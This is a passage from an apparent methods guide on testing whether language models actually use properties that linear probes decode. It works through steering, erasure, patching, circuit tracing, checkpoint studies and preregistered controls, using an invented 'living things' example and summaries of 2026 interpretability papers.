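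Two problems weaken this comparison. The 5.6% comes from the last of Llama's 32 layers, where the logit lens is the model's own prediction, so the unsteered model was rarely about to name the capital as its next word. Steering was also judged more leniently, since it succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the logit lens had to predict the answer's first token as the very next token. A small non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, which supports the narrower conclusion that failing to decode something with one method does not show that the network lacks it. Nadaf did not test linear probes for a property such as being alive, so the results provide little evidence about them.

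### Dose curves, random directions and damage

A steering result at one strength is hard to interpret, so the researcher should try several strengths. A useful unit is the gap between the class averages along *w*, since a push of 1 then moves the average tool to the average animal's position along that direction. These invented results are for the kettle prompt, which starts at −4.0.

| Push, in gaps | Change along *w* | Change along a random direction | Change in predictions on unrelated text |
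|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +1.7 | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | +3.5 | +0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | +6.8 | +0.2 | 0.06 |
| 2 | +7.9 | +1.0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | +4.3 | +3.9 | 2.70 |

Here the answer changes to "yes" before the push exceeds the usual difference between tools and animals, with little effect on other text. At four times that difference, a random push of the same length works almost as well, so damage to the model could explain the result. A change that appeared only at that strength would be poor evidence that the network uses *w*.

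The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. Sadeghi and Becker steered at six strengths, measured the divergence on 200 neutral sentences, and compared the effects of different directions at the same divergence. This is fairer than comparing pushes of equal length, because a push along one direction may disrupt the model much more than an equal push along another. Matching the divergence on neutral sentences still doesn't guarantee equal disruption on the task itself, so the researcher should also ask the model unrelated questions about the same nouns, such as whether an otter is larger than a car.

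Random directions matter most when the model is already uncertain. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the three models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, this raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 points, compared with 7, 9 and 1 points for random directions with the same side effect. Where the models gave the same wrong answer each time, steering raised the share by only 5, 4 and 2 points. A steering test should therefore include nouns that the model classifies confidently, with their results reported separately.

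### Removal and defaults

If "non-living" is the default, removing the evidence for life should change the model's answer for the otter to "no" and leave its answer for the kettle at "no". Jumelet and colleagues saw this pattern in their LSTM, whose bias terms alone favoured singular verbs even after plural subjects. If the network has evidence for both classes, removing it should leave the model without a clear answer for either noun.

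This prediction depends on the value of the component along *w* after removal. The simple formula sets it to zero, but zero may be far from its value in any real activation. Suppose every activation includes a constant offset of 3 along *w*. In the two-sided code, animals then average 4, tools 2 and invented words 3, and the answer changes at 3. In the one-sided code, animals average 4, tools and invented words both average 3, and the answer changes at 3.5.

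| Component set to | Evidence for both classes | Default to non-living |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | "No" for otter and kettle | "No" for otter and kettle |
| Midpoint of the class averages | Undecided about both | Undecided about both |
| Average for invented words | Undecided about both | "No" for otter and kettle |

Setting the component to zero gives the pattern expected of a default in both networks. With a constant of −3, both networks would answer "yes" to everything. A similar offset might explain why Gemma refused slightly more after its refusal direction was removed. LEACE moves both classes to the overall average, which is the midpoint if the classes are the same size, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two networks either.

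Only the average for invented words separates them. As with swaps, though, a change along *w* alone would miss evidence about tools in other directions. Because that evidence would also help to separate tools from animals, a full erasure should find it. If *P* is the matrix that projects onto all the erased directions and *n* is the average activation for invented words, the researcher can use

*h*′ = *h* + *P*(*n* − *h*)

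This gives every noun the same neutral value in those directions and leaves the rest of its activation unchanged. As in the patching tests, the researcher should also use vague words such as "item" and reverse the question. Even if the answer for the kettle stays at "no", a change in its logit difference from −8 to −4 would suggest that the erasure removed evidence about tools.

Elazar and colleagues hid each word from BERT and erased information about broad parts of speech from its activations. Accuracy at predicting the hidden word fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often replaced the conjunctions and determiners with nouns and verbs. There are few conjunctions and determiners, so knowing the part of speech narrows down the choice of word much more than it does for nouns, which could explain the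 larger drops. The erasure method, INLP, also pushes activations towards zero, which need not be neutral. Researchers therefore need to rule out both explanations before taking an asymmetry after erasure as a sign that a model defaults to certain parts of speech.

### Why symmetric steering does not rule out a default

Suppose adding *w* makes the model call a kettle living and subtracting it makes the model call an otter non-living. A network that represents only evidence for life, and answers "non-living" by default, would behave the same way, because adding *w* gives the kettle that evidence and subtracting *w* removes it from the otter. The result therefore doesn't show that the network has evidence for both classes.

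A large push can also work through a normally inactive pathway, as a swap can. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three hidden units, each inactive unless its input is positive. The network answers A if any unit is active and defaults to B if none is. Each class has two ordinary inputs, and the steering vector is the average A input minus the average B input.

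| Input | Active unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A inputs | First or second | A |
| Ordinary B inputs | None | B |
| First B input plus the vector | Third | A |
| Second B input plus the vector | First | A |
| Either A input minus the vector | None | B |

Steering changes the answer in both directions, although the network has no unit for B. In one case it works only by activating the third unit, which is inactive for every ordinary input.

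Grant and colleagues also found that, in larger models, three common kinds of intervention moved activations further from the natural range than ordinary samples differed from each other. They stress that some of these results may still be valid, since later layers may ignore the difference. Even so, steering needs the same check as swaps for activations outside their usual range.

Steering an invented word such as "blicket" is more informative than steering "otter" or "kettle". If the network has evidence for both classes, a moderate push in either direction should move "blicket" into the normal range for animals or tools. If the network instead treats words as non-living by default, "blicket" already lies among the tools, and a push away from "living" moves it further along the direction than any ordinary noun. The model may then answer "no" more strongly when asked whether a blicket is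 living, but that would not show that it ever detects non-living things in real sentences.

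## Causal evidence that does not rest on the probe

Evidence is independent of the probe when a flaw in the probe could not also have produced it. A study might report that the living-things probe works in new templates, and that both swapping and steering along its direction change the model's answers. All three results depend on one fitted vector, *w*. If *w* mainly tracks whether a noun names something that moves, every test could succeed for that reason.

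### Three ways to depend on the probe

Two results that share training data can also share its confounds. If the animal nouns in the training set are mostly common words and the tool nouns mostly rare ones, a difference-of-means direction and a logistic regression direction will both pick up word frequency, so their agreement adds little evidence. The researcher should fit the second direction to different nouns, chosen so that frequency is not correlated with class.

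Swapping, erasing and steering along *w* all alter the same component, so anything else mixed into *w* affects all three results. The researcher can check the conclusion with a method that does not involve *w*, such as whole-activation patching or a subspace learned from swaps on other nouns.

The worst case is a shared outcome measure. Suppose a researcher steers the kettle's activation along *w* and reports that the probe now classifies it as living. With *w* scaled to length 1, the new score is

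*w* · (*h* + *αw*) + *b* = *s* + *α*

Adding the vector raises the probe's score by exactly *α* whatever the network does, even in an untrained network. A second probe at a later layer is only slightly better, because the residual stream may simply carry the added vector forward. The researcher should measure the model's answer instead, preferably to a question that was not used to produce the probe's labels.

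### Consequences absent from the probe's training

If a swap makes the model treat a kettle as living, it should also change the model's answers to related questions, such as whether the kettle grows. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described tests of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The Jacobian lens finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary without labels or a classifier. At each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activation would change the network's final activations at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. Combining this average with the output layer's weights gives the directions. On average, pushing the activation along a word's direction makes the model more likely to produce that word, at the same position or a later one.

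To swap two concepts, the researchers measured how much of each word's direction the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. They did this at every token position across a band of layers. The model originally completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered "6", although neither animal's name appears in the prompt. In another test, swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

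These examples are among the successes. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like "spider", the swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A broader test applied swaps between countries, months, animals and number words to 16 kinds of question. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Country swaps worked best and number-word swaps worked poorly.

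The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would just replace one answer with another. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at layers about 17% earlier, which suggests the model uses the animal to work out the answer.

They also built a direction for each unstated concept from average activations on prompts that hinted at the concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part made from the word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it gave the expected answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. A direction that identifies a concept well can therefore consist mostly of components that have little effect on the answer.

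A concept that affects one task may not affect another. In a test with Spanish passages, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
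| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches language | Yes | Yes |

The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks, but the last two tasks did not depend on it. A claim that the network uses a property should therefore specify which task the network uses it for.

The change from "8" to "6" cannot come from a default alone, because removing "spider" would not lead to "6" in particular. With a yes/no property, a default alone could explain the change. The researcher would therefore need to compare swapping "animal" for "tool" with setting the "animal" component to its average for invented words, as with the "kettle" and "blicket" donors.

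Related questions can also show whether the probe's direction represents "living" or only "animal". Suppose the researcher copies the otter's value along *w* into a prompt about a fern. If *w* represents "living", the value should hardly change, because the fern is already alive. If *w* represents "animal", the model may start to answer "yes" when asked whether the fern has a mouth.

A failed swap is hard to interpret because the lens has directions only for concepts that match a single token, and most failures occurred where the original concept was weakly present in the lens. Because the swaps covered every position and many layers, a success does not show which activation matters. The method may also work less well in other models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the model Minerva-7B, concludes that the lens is mainly useful for reading activations, not for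 intervening on them.

### Edits to the prompt

A researcher can avoid the probe by editing the prompt and measuring the model's behaviour instead of the probe's score. The minimal pairs described earlier provide suitable edits.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *Would this change your answer?* with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to find the cause, and a separate judge rates how well the results support the agent's explanation.

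In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a whole number from 0 to one less than "max" and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not, so the cause seems to be names that suggest a range.

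For their evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by no more than 15. They left out the cases in between, which is sensible because with 30 responses to each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference can reach about 25 points.

They then tested whether tools that read activations help to predict the effect of an edit. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools:

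- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists its active features

None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor gave the same result. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but both were often already clear from the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

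Karvonen and colleagues' result suggests that finding a concept in an activation is weak evidence that the concept caused the behaviour. In their summary, they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools they tested as "only suggestive". They did not test linear probes, and they excluded patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the experiment. The result is therefore no evidence against the interventions described earlier.

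In the living-things study, editing the prompt can test whether the model's answers depend on a default. The researcher could start with "A blicket eats fish. Is it a living thing?" and insert either "It is made of steel" or the neutral "It is kept by the river" before the question. If the network detects only evidence for life, both sentences should have about the same effect. If it also detects evidence against life, the steel sentence should lower the logit difference more than the neutral one.

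This would show that the input matters, but not which activation contains the evidence. For example, the model might use the steel sentence only at the last token, and then the activation the probe reads, at the noun, would contain nothing about that sentence.

### Tracing what feeds the probe

Circuit tracing is a search for the steps that lead from the input to the probe's score. Palit, Draye and colleagues call their version Concept-Targeted Attribution (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026).

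1. They approximate the network's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate model that rewrites each layer's output as a sum of a few features from that layer and earlier ones.
2. They run a prompt and hold the attention patterns and other non-linear parts at the values they take on that prompt. The remaining calculation is linear, so they can work out how much each feature contributes to later features.
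3. They trace these contributions to the probe's score and keep the features that account for most of the effect.

They also traced the features that led to the model's next word, then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's circuit and measured the effect in Gemma-2-2B.

| Concept | Probe's score before removal | Probe's score after removal | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% |
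| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% |

Removing the features found only in the next-word circuit had the opposite effect, changing the next word in 92–100% of cases and leaving the probe's score almost unchanged. Palit and colleagues conclude that the network uses largely separate mechanisms to represent these concepts and to choose its output.

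The evidence for that conclusion depends heavily on the probe. The researchers chose features for their influence on the probe's score and then used the same score as the outcome, so the drop mainly confirms that the tracing found features that feed the probe. The next word stayed stable partly because they left out every feature in the next-word circuit. The table therefore gives no reason to think the model uses what the probe reads.

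Tracing is more useful for finding what the probe responds to. For sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the kind of text. For reasoning, one feature appeared in 71 prompts that required several steps and in none that required simple recall. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". The two classes came from different question datasets, so this probe may rely partly on how the questions are phrased.

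Some of the results are consistent with "non-toxic" being the default. Two features for insults and swear words were each present in about half the toxicity prompts, and a regression predicted that the toxicity score would fall below the cut-off without them. But features for neutral or analytical wording also lowered the predicted score, so the probe may receive evidence for both classes.

For reasoning, every test prompt had a negative score, which Palit and colleagues interpret as the probe detecting the absence of a signal. But a probe score of zero does not necessarily mean that a signal is absent, as the earlier example with a constant offset showed.

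Transcoder features do have a natural zero, which could help test for defaults. In the living-things study, the researcher could look for features that lower the probe's score for "kettle" but not for "blicket". If such features exist and also affect the model's answer, the network uses evidence about tools. Finding none would be weak evidence for a default, because the transcoder can miss features or merge several into one. Holding the attention patterns fixed also hides why the network moved information from one token to another.

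### Following the network through training

Researchers can use checkpoints, copies of a network saved during training, to compare when a property becomes readable with when the model starts to answer correctly. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight checkpoints each. The tasks included choosing the right answer despite distracting cues or a misleading prior expectation.

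The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000. The table shows how well the largest model's own scores separated the answers, along with the effect of steering along the probe's direction. Xun measured that effect in standard deviations from the average effect of random directions of the same length.

| Training step | AUROC of the model's answers | Steering effect |
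|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.632 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.752 | +1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

Across all models, the steering effect was within two standard deviations in 43 of 48 cases. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions. Four of the five exceptions were negative and occurred in the first 2,000 steps. Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal.

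The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The probes could decode the property long before the models answered well, but steering never became reliably effective. The study therefore does not show when, or whether, the representation began to affect the output. By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers had an AUROC of 0.968, so it was using relevant information. Steering may have failed because the model's output did not depend on the probe's direction.

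Steering strength is another possible explanation. In the largest model, the typical size of the component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. A push of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical component at the first checkpoint, but less than half of it at the last. Xun reports that changing the strength did not produce an effect in the cases that lacked one. Even so, scaling each push to the gap between the class averages at that checkpoint would make the comparison fairer.

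The probes' early success also needs a baseline from step 0, because a high AUROC at step 1,000 may reflect the wording of the prompts rather than anything the models had learned. A repeat with two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave weaker results in the same direction.

Xun's steering tests use the probe's direction, but the models' own answers can be recorded without it and could help to identify a default. In the living-things study, the researcher would record the answers for animals, tools and invented words at each checkpoint. If the model defaults to non-living, it might first answer "no" for every noun. Its accuracy on animals would then rise, while invented words would continue to score like tools. If the model later developed evidence about tools, their scores would move away from those of invented words. This timing would not identify the cause, because many abilities develop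 during the same period.

The researcher should also check that the checkpoint files differ. Before collecting results, Xun found that one public copy of Pythia-2.8B contained identical weights under different step numbers, and switched to an intact version.

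## Deciding whether to accept the claim

Few researchers have time to run every test described so far, and an early result often makes later tests unnecessary, so this order puts the quickest steps first.

| Step | Main cost | What the result can make unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and its scope | Writing | A claim about decoding alone needs no interventions |
| 2. Test new templates and stimuli | One run per prompt, which covers every layer | If plants score like tools, later tests need only consider a narrower claim such as "animal" |
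| 3. Patch single stimuli | One run per pair and layer | If replacing the whole activation has no effect, there is little reason to swap one direction at that site |
| 4. Swap or erase the direction | Fitting directions and running many controls | If this has no effect where whole-activation patching works, the claim that the network uses this direction needs no further support |
| 5. Seek independent evidence | New data, questions or methods | – |

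In the living-things study, 100 new nouns in eight templates need 800 runs, and each run gives the activations at every layer. Patching 20 donors into each of 20 animal prompts needs 400 runs for a single layer, or 12,800 for a model with 32 layers, and controls need further runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, estimate that their experiments took about 150 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Testing 60 random directions in one model took about 50 of those hours.

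This order suits a claim about a probe. A poor result in step 2 does not show that the network lacks the property, so a researcher mainly interested in the network can go straight to whole-activation patching, which does not use the probe.

### What to fix in advance

The researcher should write a plan before seeing any test results. These entries are for the living-things study.

| Decision | Example |
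|---|---|
| Claim | The network detects both living and non-living things, and uses both kinds of evidence to say whether something is alive |
| Scope | One model, common English nouns, sentence frames drawn from one corpus |
| Layer and position | The layer with the highest AUROC on the two development templates, at the noun's last token |
| Metrics | AUROC and accuracy for each template, *p* for each noun, change in logit difference for each patch |
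| Exclusions | Recipient nouns with more than one token, but never a noun because of its probe score or patching result |
| Thresholds | AUROC of at least 0.90 and accuracy of at least 0.85 in every template; two donors count as equal if the 95% interval for their difference lies within ±1.0 |
| Result against the claim | Invented words have an average *p* below 0.2, and tool and invented donors count as equal |
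| Inconclusive result | The interval includes both 0 and a difference of 1.0, or the test fails to find an effect known to be there |

Choosing the layer involves a trade-off. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the information that produced the answer. The paper's rule is to choose the site without looking at any intervention results and to analyse the test data only once. This prevents a search for a layer where the intervention happens to work. But it also makes a null result more likely, because the model may not use the property at the layer where a probe reads it best. The alternative is to choose the layer by its intervention results on separate nouns and templates. Either approach is sound if the final test data play no part in the choice.

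The plan should also name the controls. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, a direction with an R² of 0.95 had a clearly larger effect than a random direction matched to the activations' variance. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect, so Eftekharizadeh did not accept the causal claim. In the living-things study, the researcher should swap along both random directions and a direction fitted to shuffled "living" and "non-living" labels.

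Requiring a minimum probe score can make some interventions unnecessary, but a direction that passes may still be ineffective. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, the ineffective direction scored 0.710, above the paper's threshold of 0.70. The paper advises against applying this threshold elsewhere because the evidence comes from only three models.

Verdicts should appear alongside the estimates behind them. Xun's study of training checkpoints had a preregistered rule that counted a trend as decided if its 95% interval excluded zero. For one model, the interval excluded zero by 0.0000000000058. Even counting that model, only three of the six trends were decided, so the study reported "indeterminate", an outcome its plan had provided for.

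### Near-perfect probes, different intervention results

Zhang and colleagues asked whether models trained on images and text use vision-related information when they reason about text alone. For each model, they took the difference between the average representations of text and images, and removed that direction while the model worked on text-only tasks. In one task, the model judges whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point, and in a control task, whether a logical expression is true.

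In the three main checks, removing the direction should harm spatial tasks more than symbolic ones, random directions should not have the same effect, and the effect should be concentrated in a few layers. Two supporting analyses test whether the harm grows with a task's spatial demands and whether amplifying or restoring the direction reduces the harm.

An appendix says that a model counts as a positive case only if it passes four checks, but it doesn't specify which supporting analysis is the fourth. The choice could change the verdict for some models. Qwen3-VL-8B would fail if the fourth check required the harm to grow with spatial demands. Chameleon-7B would be doubtful if the check required restoring the model's own direction to work better than restoring a random one, because the former recovered 8.0 points of accuracy and the latter recovered 6.8 on average.

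The table compares Chameleon-7B with one of the two pathways in another model, BAGEL. Selectivity is the change in accuracy on the control task minus the change on the spatial task, in percentage points.

| Test | Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | BAGEL, image-understanding pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the whole activation, telling the two tasks apart | 1.000 | At least 0.999 |
| The same, using only the tested direction | 1.000 | 0.729 |
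| Probe for whether the movements end ahead of or behind the start (guessing scores 0.67) | 0.842 | 0.825 |
| Selectivity after removing the direction | +33.2 | −7.3 |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are almost uninformative, because the two tasks use different words and a probe could tell them apart by vocabulary. The third row is a better test, and the models score almost equally on it. Yet removal had a selective effect only in Chameleon, where accuracy fell by 27.6 points on the spatial task and rose by 5.6 on the control task. Zhang and colleagues removed the whole component in Chameleon but only 30% of it in BAGEL, so the two results are not quite comparable. Removing half of it in BAGEL still did not produce a selective effect (selectivity was −10.9). Removing 16 directions harmed the control tasks more than the spatial ones.

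The Chameleon result also has a problem, because accuracy fell far below chance. The navigation question has two possible answers, so a model that lost its spatial information and answered at random would score about 50%. Chameleon fell from 42.0% to 14.4%, and another model, Emu3, fell from 41.6% to zero. Removal must have had some other effect, such as making the models give the wrong answer more often or give answers that could not count as either option. The control task would not necessarily reveal this, because its answers are "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". Reporting how often each model gave a valid answer would help settle this.

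The choice of control tasks matters too. In BAGEL's other pathway, which generates images, removing half the component gave a selectivity of +16.8, and none of 22 random directions matched it. But the same intervention lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 53.6 points, so the effect was much less specific to spatial reasoning than it first appeared.

One of the study's null results came from estimating the wrong direction. In the larger Chameleon-30B, removing the direction had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strength. Zhang and colleagues had estimated that direction without showing the model real images. When they estimated it again from real images, processed by the model's own image tokenizer, removing it from the middle layers lowered navigation accuracy by 33.6 points and control accuracy by only 0.4.

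### A preregistered decision tree

Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, planned a sequence of tests with a rule for every outcome. The tests used a transformer with 25.7 million parameters that predicted the effect of changing one variable on another. In problems where the correlation in the data had the opposite sign to the true causal effect, the model followed the correlation, even though earlier work had found that a linear probe could decode the causal structure from its activations.

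Before collecting the data for each stage, Xun archived the thresholds, the test problems and the exact sentence to publish for each outcome, along with digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes. In the table, bias is the effect the model predicts when the true effect is zero, as estimated from a fitted line.

| Stage | Main condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch in activations from a counterpart run with the desired behaviour | Larger effect than control sites, and at least half the shift from blanking out the misleading data | Passed, with 89% of that shift at the best site |
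| Steer only when a detector finds that the model needs it | Bias of 0.08 or less | Failed, with a bias of 0.382 |
| Steer every time | Bias of 0.08 or less | Failed, with a bias of 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength |

In the second stage, the detector never triggered on the 2,400 answers that needed steering, so the intervention never ran on them. The detector did trigger on about 7% of the answers to ordinary problems, which did not need steering. Xun's log at first recorded the result as evidence that steering does not work, and the problem was found only by checking the records for individual answers. Any intervention study should report how often the intervention changed an activation and by how much.

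For the third stage, Xun removed the detector and defined new outcomes in advance. Successful steering would mean that only the detector had been at fault, while failure would mean that the linear directions themselves were inadequate. Xun also defined labels for intermediate, underpowered and unclassifiable results. The design is a good way to separate two explanations for the same failure, although Xun chose it after seeing how the model did on the same 50 problems.

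Stronger steering reduced the bias, but it also reduced the slope of the fitted line, which measures how closely the model's answers follow the true effect. At full strength, the slope had fallen from 0.824 to 0.572, a drop of about 31%, and the bias had fallen by about the same proportion. Making every answer 31% smaller would produce the same result without correcting the model's reliance on correlation, so the lower bias doesn't show that steering partly worked.

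For this outcome, Xun preregistered the claim that the family of linear directions at this site is "bounded as a whole". That is too broad, because the experiment tested only two ways of building a direction, at no more than two strengths. Preregistration prevented Xun from changing the claim to suit the result, but it could not ensure that the experiment could support the claim as worded.

### Why a null result needs a positive control

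A null result could mean that the network does not use the property, or that the method missed a real effect. Suppose a test finds a real effect 90% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A null result is then 9.5 times as likely when there is no effect as when there is one (95% against 10%). If the test finds a real effect only 20% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.2 (95% against 80%), and a null result is very weak evidence that there is no effect.

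A positive control is a case with a known effect that the method should find. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether removing sparse-autoencoder features harmed a model's predictions of the words associated with them. As a positive control, it also removed directions calculated to influence those predictions. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions. In Pythia-410M, removing them often had the opposite of the expected effect, so a null result for a feature in that model is weak evidence that the feature has no effect.

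Even the 90% may overstate how well the test detects ordinary features, because the control directions were chosen for their influence. The results also depended on the type of intervention. Across both models, removing a feature supported 45% of the proposed links between features and words, while activating it where it was normally inactive supported 65%.

Random controls show the smallest effect the method can distinguish from noise. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), patching eight selected components had an estimated effect of 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.67. Patching three random attention heads could produce effects of about 0.4 in either direction, so the result cannot show that the selected components are unimportant. In Xun's checkpoint study, the typical effect of a random direction rose from 0.004 in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest, so a null result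 in the largest model is compatible with much larger real effects than one in the smallest.

The checks on an intervention also need positive controls. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) added hidden pathways to four pretrained models, which made it possible to tell when an intervention worked only through a hidden pathway. On a task about gender, the distance between the patched activation and ordinary activations was worse than chance at identifying these cases. The network may therefore process a patched activation abnormally even when the activation looks normal.

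In the living-things study, the researcher could add a small vector to every tool donor, scaled on separate prompts to lower the logit difference by 1.0. If the comparison between tool and invented donors then shows no difference, something is wrong with the procedure. With 20 animals and the standard deviation of 0.8 used earlier, the test would detect a difference of 1.0 almost always and one of 0.5 about three-quarters of the time. This control checks the code and the sample size, but it cannot show that the researcher chose the right site. If an otter donor changes the answer for a kettle, that would show that the noun's activation can affect the answer at that site.

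Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion "not established" after a failed test. This is right when there is no positive control. With a suitable control, the researcher can also conclude that an effect above a stated size is unlikely for this intervention, site and task.

### The verdict on living things

These are the final invented results for the living-things study.

| Test | Result | What follows |
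|---|---|---|
| New nouns in eight new templates | Every template passes | The probe does not depend on the training sentences |
| Plants | Average *p* of 0.32; the model itself says that only 24 of 100 are living | The signal does not cover living things in general |
| Corals and barnacles; robots and rivers | Average *p* of 0.88; 0.05 | The signal is not for movement |
| Invented words; vague words such as "item" | Average *p* of 0.02; 0.04 | Nouns without evidence fall with tools |
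| Tool and invented donors in 20 animal prompts | Both change "yes" to "no", with a mean difference of −0.1 (95% interval −0.5 to +0.3) | Tools add no evidence large enough to matter |
| The same donors with "It eats fish" added to the prompt | Both give "yes", with a mean difference of −0.2 (−0.6 to +0.2) | The output was not hiding a difference |
| Erasure, with the erased directions set to their average for invented words | The answer changes for 94 of 100 animals and 1 of 100 tools; a new linear probe falls to chance | The model needs the evidence for animals, but tools keep their answer without evidence |
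| "It is made of steel" or a neutral sentence added to a prompt about a blicket that eats fish | Both change the logit difference by less than 0.3 | A test without the probe also finds no evidence against life |

The results on invented words rule out four of the six accounts in the earlier table of predictions. The remaining two are a signal for living things and a signal for animals, each with a default to non-living. The results on plants rule out the signal for living things. Patching and erasure show that the model uses the signal for animals when it answers the question. The equal effects of the two donors are informative because the positive control with the added vector succeeded.

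The researcher can therefore accept this claim: "Across wordings like those sampled, the network detects animals and uses that evidence to classify things as living or non-living. It treats tools as non-living by default." The original claim, that the network represents living as opposed to non-living, fails because the signal does not extend to most plants and there is no sign that the network detects evidence for the non-living class.

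Suppose only the plant result changes, so that plants have an average *p* of 0.94 and the model labels 96 of 100 as living. The researcher can then accept a signal for living things, at least for animals and plants. The network still defaults to non-living, because the results for invented words and tools are the same.

Suppose instead that the plant result stays the same, but an invented donor lowers the logit difference for an animal by only 3.7, while a tool donor still lowers it by 7.2. The tool's activation now adds its own evidence, so default routing no longer explains the result. As explained for swaps, this evidence must lie outside the probe's direction. The researcher could say that the network detects animals and appears to detect tools too, but would need the same result with pebbles and clouds to say that it detects non-living things. The researcher would also need to explain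 the erasure result, because erasing evidence about tools should have weakened the network's answer for them. The evidence may be non-linear, which a non-linear probe could help check.

### Wording for other patterns

| Pattern of results | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| The probe works on new nouns in the training templates only | "A linear probe can separate animals from tools in these sentences" |
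| It also works in new templates | "One direction separates animals from tools across wordings like those sampled" |
| In new templates, AUROC stays high but accuracy falls | "The direction generalises, but the cut-off does not" |
| Statements pass and questions fail | "The direction works in statements", without averaging the two |
| Invented words score like tools, with no interventions | "The probe's scores are consistent with a default to non-living" |
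| Invented words fall midway, and both animal and tool donors have effects beyond those of invented ones | "The network uses evidence for both animals and tools" |
| The whole-activation patch works, but swapping the probe's direction does not | "This site affects the answer, but we have not shown that the probe's direction does" |
| The intervention has no effect, and the positive control works | "We found no effect above the stated size at this site on this task" |
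| The intervention has no effect, and the positive control fails or is missing | "The probe can decode the property, but we do not know whether the network uses it" |
| A shuffled-label direction or a same-class donor works about as well | "The intervention changes the output, but we have not shown that the property is responsible" |
| The intervention moves the output the wrong way | "The direction affects the output, but not in the way we predicted" |

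The last pattern differs from a null result. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a difference-of-means direction separated real entities from made-up ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering along it was meant to make the model decline questions about made-up entities, but the model declined less often and invented more answers. The paper suggests that the direction captured differences in prompt structure. The experiment doesn't support the claim that this direction makes the model decline, but it shows that changing the activation along it can affect the answer.
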